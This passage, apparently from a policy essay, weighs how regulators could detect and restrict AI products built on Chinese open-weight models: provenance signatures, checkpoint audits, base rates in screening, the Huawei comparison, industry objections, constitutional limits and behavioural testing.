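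A signature doesn't prove what happened to a model before it was signed. A company could download a Qwen model, rename it and sign it, and the signature would be valid. A parent model's signature also doesn't carry over to its derivatives, because fine-tuning or even rounding the weights produces a new hash. Developers could build a chain by signing a statement that includes the hash of the model they started from. They could still leave out a link, but anyone who signed a false one would be identifiable, which would help in a False Claims Act case.

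### Training records and inspection

Retained records can prove more, as Upstage showed. Logs are easy to invent because they are mostly columns of numbers, but checkpoints are much harder to fake. An auditor can test whether the first checkpoint descends from another model, then restart training from a later one and check whether the result is close to the next. The match may not be exact, because large computer clusters don't always add numbers in the same order. The auditor must also check that the last checkpoint leads to the model in the product.

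Storing training checkpoints is affordable. At 16 bits per weight, a checkpoint of a 100-billion-parameter model takes about 200 gigabytes, so 50 of them take 10 terabytes. Restarting training from a checkpoint also requires the training data and the optimizer state, which can take several times as much space as the weights. But a developer has to decide to keep all this before training begins. A supplier that no longer has its records may be hiding something or may have deleted them routinely, so a rule that relied on records would have to require developers in advance to keep them.

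An auditor could also inspect the final weights without publishing them. The supplier would give the auditor access to them on a secure machine, and the agency would receive only the test results. This would allow the white-box tests to be used on private models such as Composer 2. The auditor would need to confirm that the inspected model is the one customers use, for example by comparing its answers with the product's. Checking for distillation would also require the training data.

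### Screening a thousand products

Inspecting every supplier would be slow and intrusive, so an agency would probably test the products' answers first and inspect only the suppliers whose products were flagged. How useful the flags are depends heavily on how common the banned models are.

Suppose an agency screens 1,000 products with a test that finds 85% of those built on a banned model and falsely flags 2% of the rest. These rates are assumptions, though not far from the best published results on small models. If a share s of the products really is derived, the share of flags that are right is

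0.85s / (0.85s + 0.02(1 − s))

| Products really derived | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 of 1,000 | 85 | 18 | 83% | 15 |
| 10 of 1,000 | 8.5 | 19.8 | 30% | 1.5 |

If 10% of products are derived, most of the test's flags are correct. If only 1% are, more than two-thirds of the flagged suppliers are innocent, even though the test is just as accurate. Half the flags are wrong when about 2.3% of products are derived.

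When more suppliers answer honestly, a larger share of the screening flags is wrong. If 90 of the 100 suppliers with derived products declare their base model when asked, only 10 derived products remain among the 910 whose suppliers say they are not derived. Screening those 910 would give an average of 8.5 correct flags and 18 false ones, so only about 32% of the flags would be correct.

The 2% also has to be the false-alarm rate for the whole search. Suppose it applied to each comparison instead, and the agency compared every product with 25 Chinese model families. Assuming independent errors, a clean product would have about a 40% chance of at least one false match, and the agency would make almost 400 false accusations.

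A second test helps a lot if its errors are unrelated to the first test's. With the same error rates, running it on the 28 or so products flagged in the 1% case would leave about 7 correct flags and 0.4 false ones, so 95% would be correct. But two tests of a model's answers may both be wrong for the same reason, such as similar training data, so inspecting the weights or training records would be a better second step. A flag is therefore a reasonable ground for an inspection but not for cancelling a contract.

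### The comparison with Huawei

The chairmen of the two House committees argue that the United States should act before Chinese models spread further. In their foreword, published by the House Committee on Homeland Security, they write that Congress was warned about Huawei and ZTE in 2012, but phone companies, most of them small and rural, kept buying the equipment because it was cheap and worked. Their second example is the drone maker DJI. Police departments, farmers and power grid operators already relied on DJI by the time the government restricted new foreign-made drones in December 2025.

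The comparison is persuasive about timing, because a product is harder to remove once many others depend on it. But it weakens the case that a ban could be enforced. An inspector can find a Huawei radio on a tower and read its label, but a copied model may not have one, as the chairmen acknowledge.

But replacing a model should usually be easier than replacing hardware. DoorDash expected its hardest case to take months, not years, and replacing a model requires no work on towers. It therefore makes sense to require records now and leave open whether to ban anything. The records would be useful with or without a ban, and they are difficult to reconstruct later.

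### Industry's case for access

On December 2, 2026, the Business Software Alliance urged lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models, arguing that companies in many sectors benefit from them, partly through lower costs (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*). Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* adds that open weights let an organisation keep control of its data and avoid dependence on one supplier. The letter acknowledges that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse", but opposes a ban because people defending computer systems against AI-equipped attackers also need capable models.

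These are arguments for open weights in general, and a supporter of an origin rule could answer that American companies should use American open models. That answer would be stronger if more of those models came in the sizes companies want. Most new derivatives are built on Chinese models, so a strict origin rule would currently remove much of the choice that the industry is defending. Nvidia also has a commercial interest in open models because it sells the chips that run them.

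Contractors have a narrower objection to bans on individual components, because they would have to vouch for parts they can't see. Such a ban could reach well beyond the vision encoder. According to Naver's technical report, the company fine-tuned a small Qwen model to judge the quality of Korean documents, used the scores to filter its training data, and adapted its tokenizer from one by OpenAI. The Korean ministry's explanation mentioned only the encoders. A buyer could easily have missed the Qwen filter because it is not in the finished model.

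The objection is strong against a ban on any foreign contribution, but much weaker against a rule limited to weights in the delivered product. Such a rule would cover Naver's encoder but not its filter, and an auditor could check compliance by inspecting the model.

### Would a ban on published weights be constitutional?

A ban that reached beyond government purchasing would also face First Amendment objections. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code because programmers use it to communicate. Courts have not settled whether it also protects model weights. People publish and discuss weights, but nobody can read a list of 100 billion numbers the way a programmer reads source code, and people use weights mainly to run models.

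Even if the weights are foreign, restricting them could violate Americans' First Amendment right to receive information. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made the post office hold communist propaganda from abroad unless the addressee asked for it. The Court upheld the law against TikTok's Chinese ownership in January 2025, but it relied on the danger that China could collect data about American users. Downloaded weights don't send data to their developer by themselves, so the government would need another justification, such as hidden behaviour, and probably better evidence for it than anyone has published so far.

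None of this is much of an obstacle to the procurement rules. The government has wide freedom to choose what it buys, and section 1532 restricts contractors only in their work for the Pentagon. Barring contractors from using Chinese models in unrelated work would be more vulnerable. A general ban would also be hard to enforce, because the weights are already on many computers and people can copy them privately.

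### Testing behaviour instead of origin

An agency could avoid most of these difficulties by testing what a product does and ignoring its ancestry. Naver's critics and defenders could have kept arguing about the encoder, but a test can show whether a model misreads photographs of Tiananmen Square. Behavioural tests also apply equally to a fine-tune, a distilled model and an American original. A Chinese derivative would pass if its developer had removed the censorship, and an American model would fail if it had learned the same slant from its training text. The Business Software Alliance has proposed a similar approach, which would admit models from any country if they meet security rules.

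For known problems, such as political slant or insecure code, behavioural testing seems clearly better. It measures the harm directly, and a supplier can fix a failure by improving the product. But someone has to repeat the tests whenever the supplier changes the model.

The approach fails for problems that nobody knows to test for, such as a hidden backdoor. A buyer who fears one has reason to care who trained the weights, even without proof that a particular model is compromised. That fear can justify an origin rule for a weapons system or a power grid. It is a much weaker reason to ban the model that summarises Airbnb's support calls, because the possible damage is smaller and ordinary security controls can limit it further.
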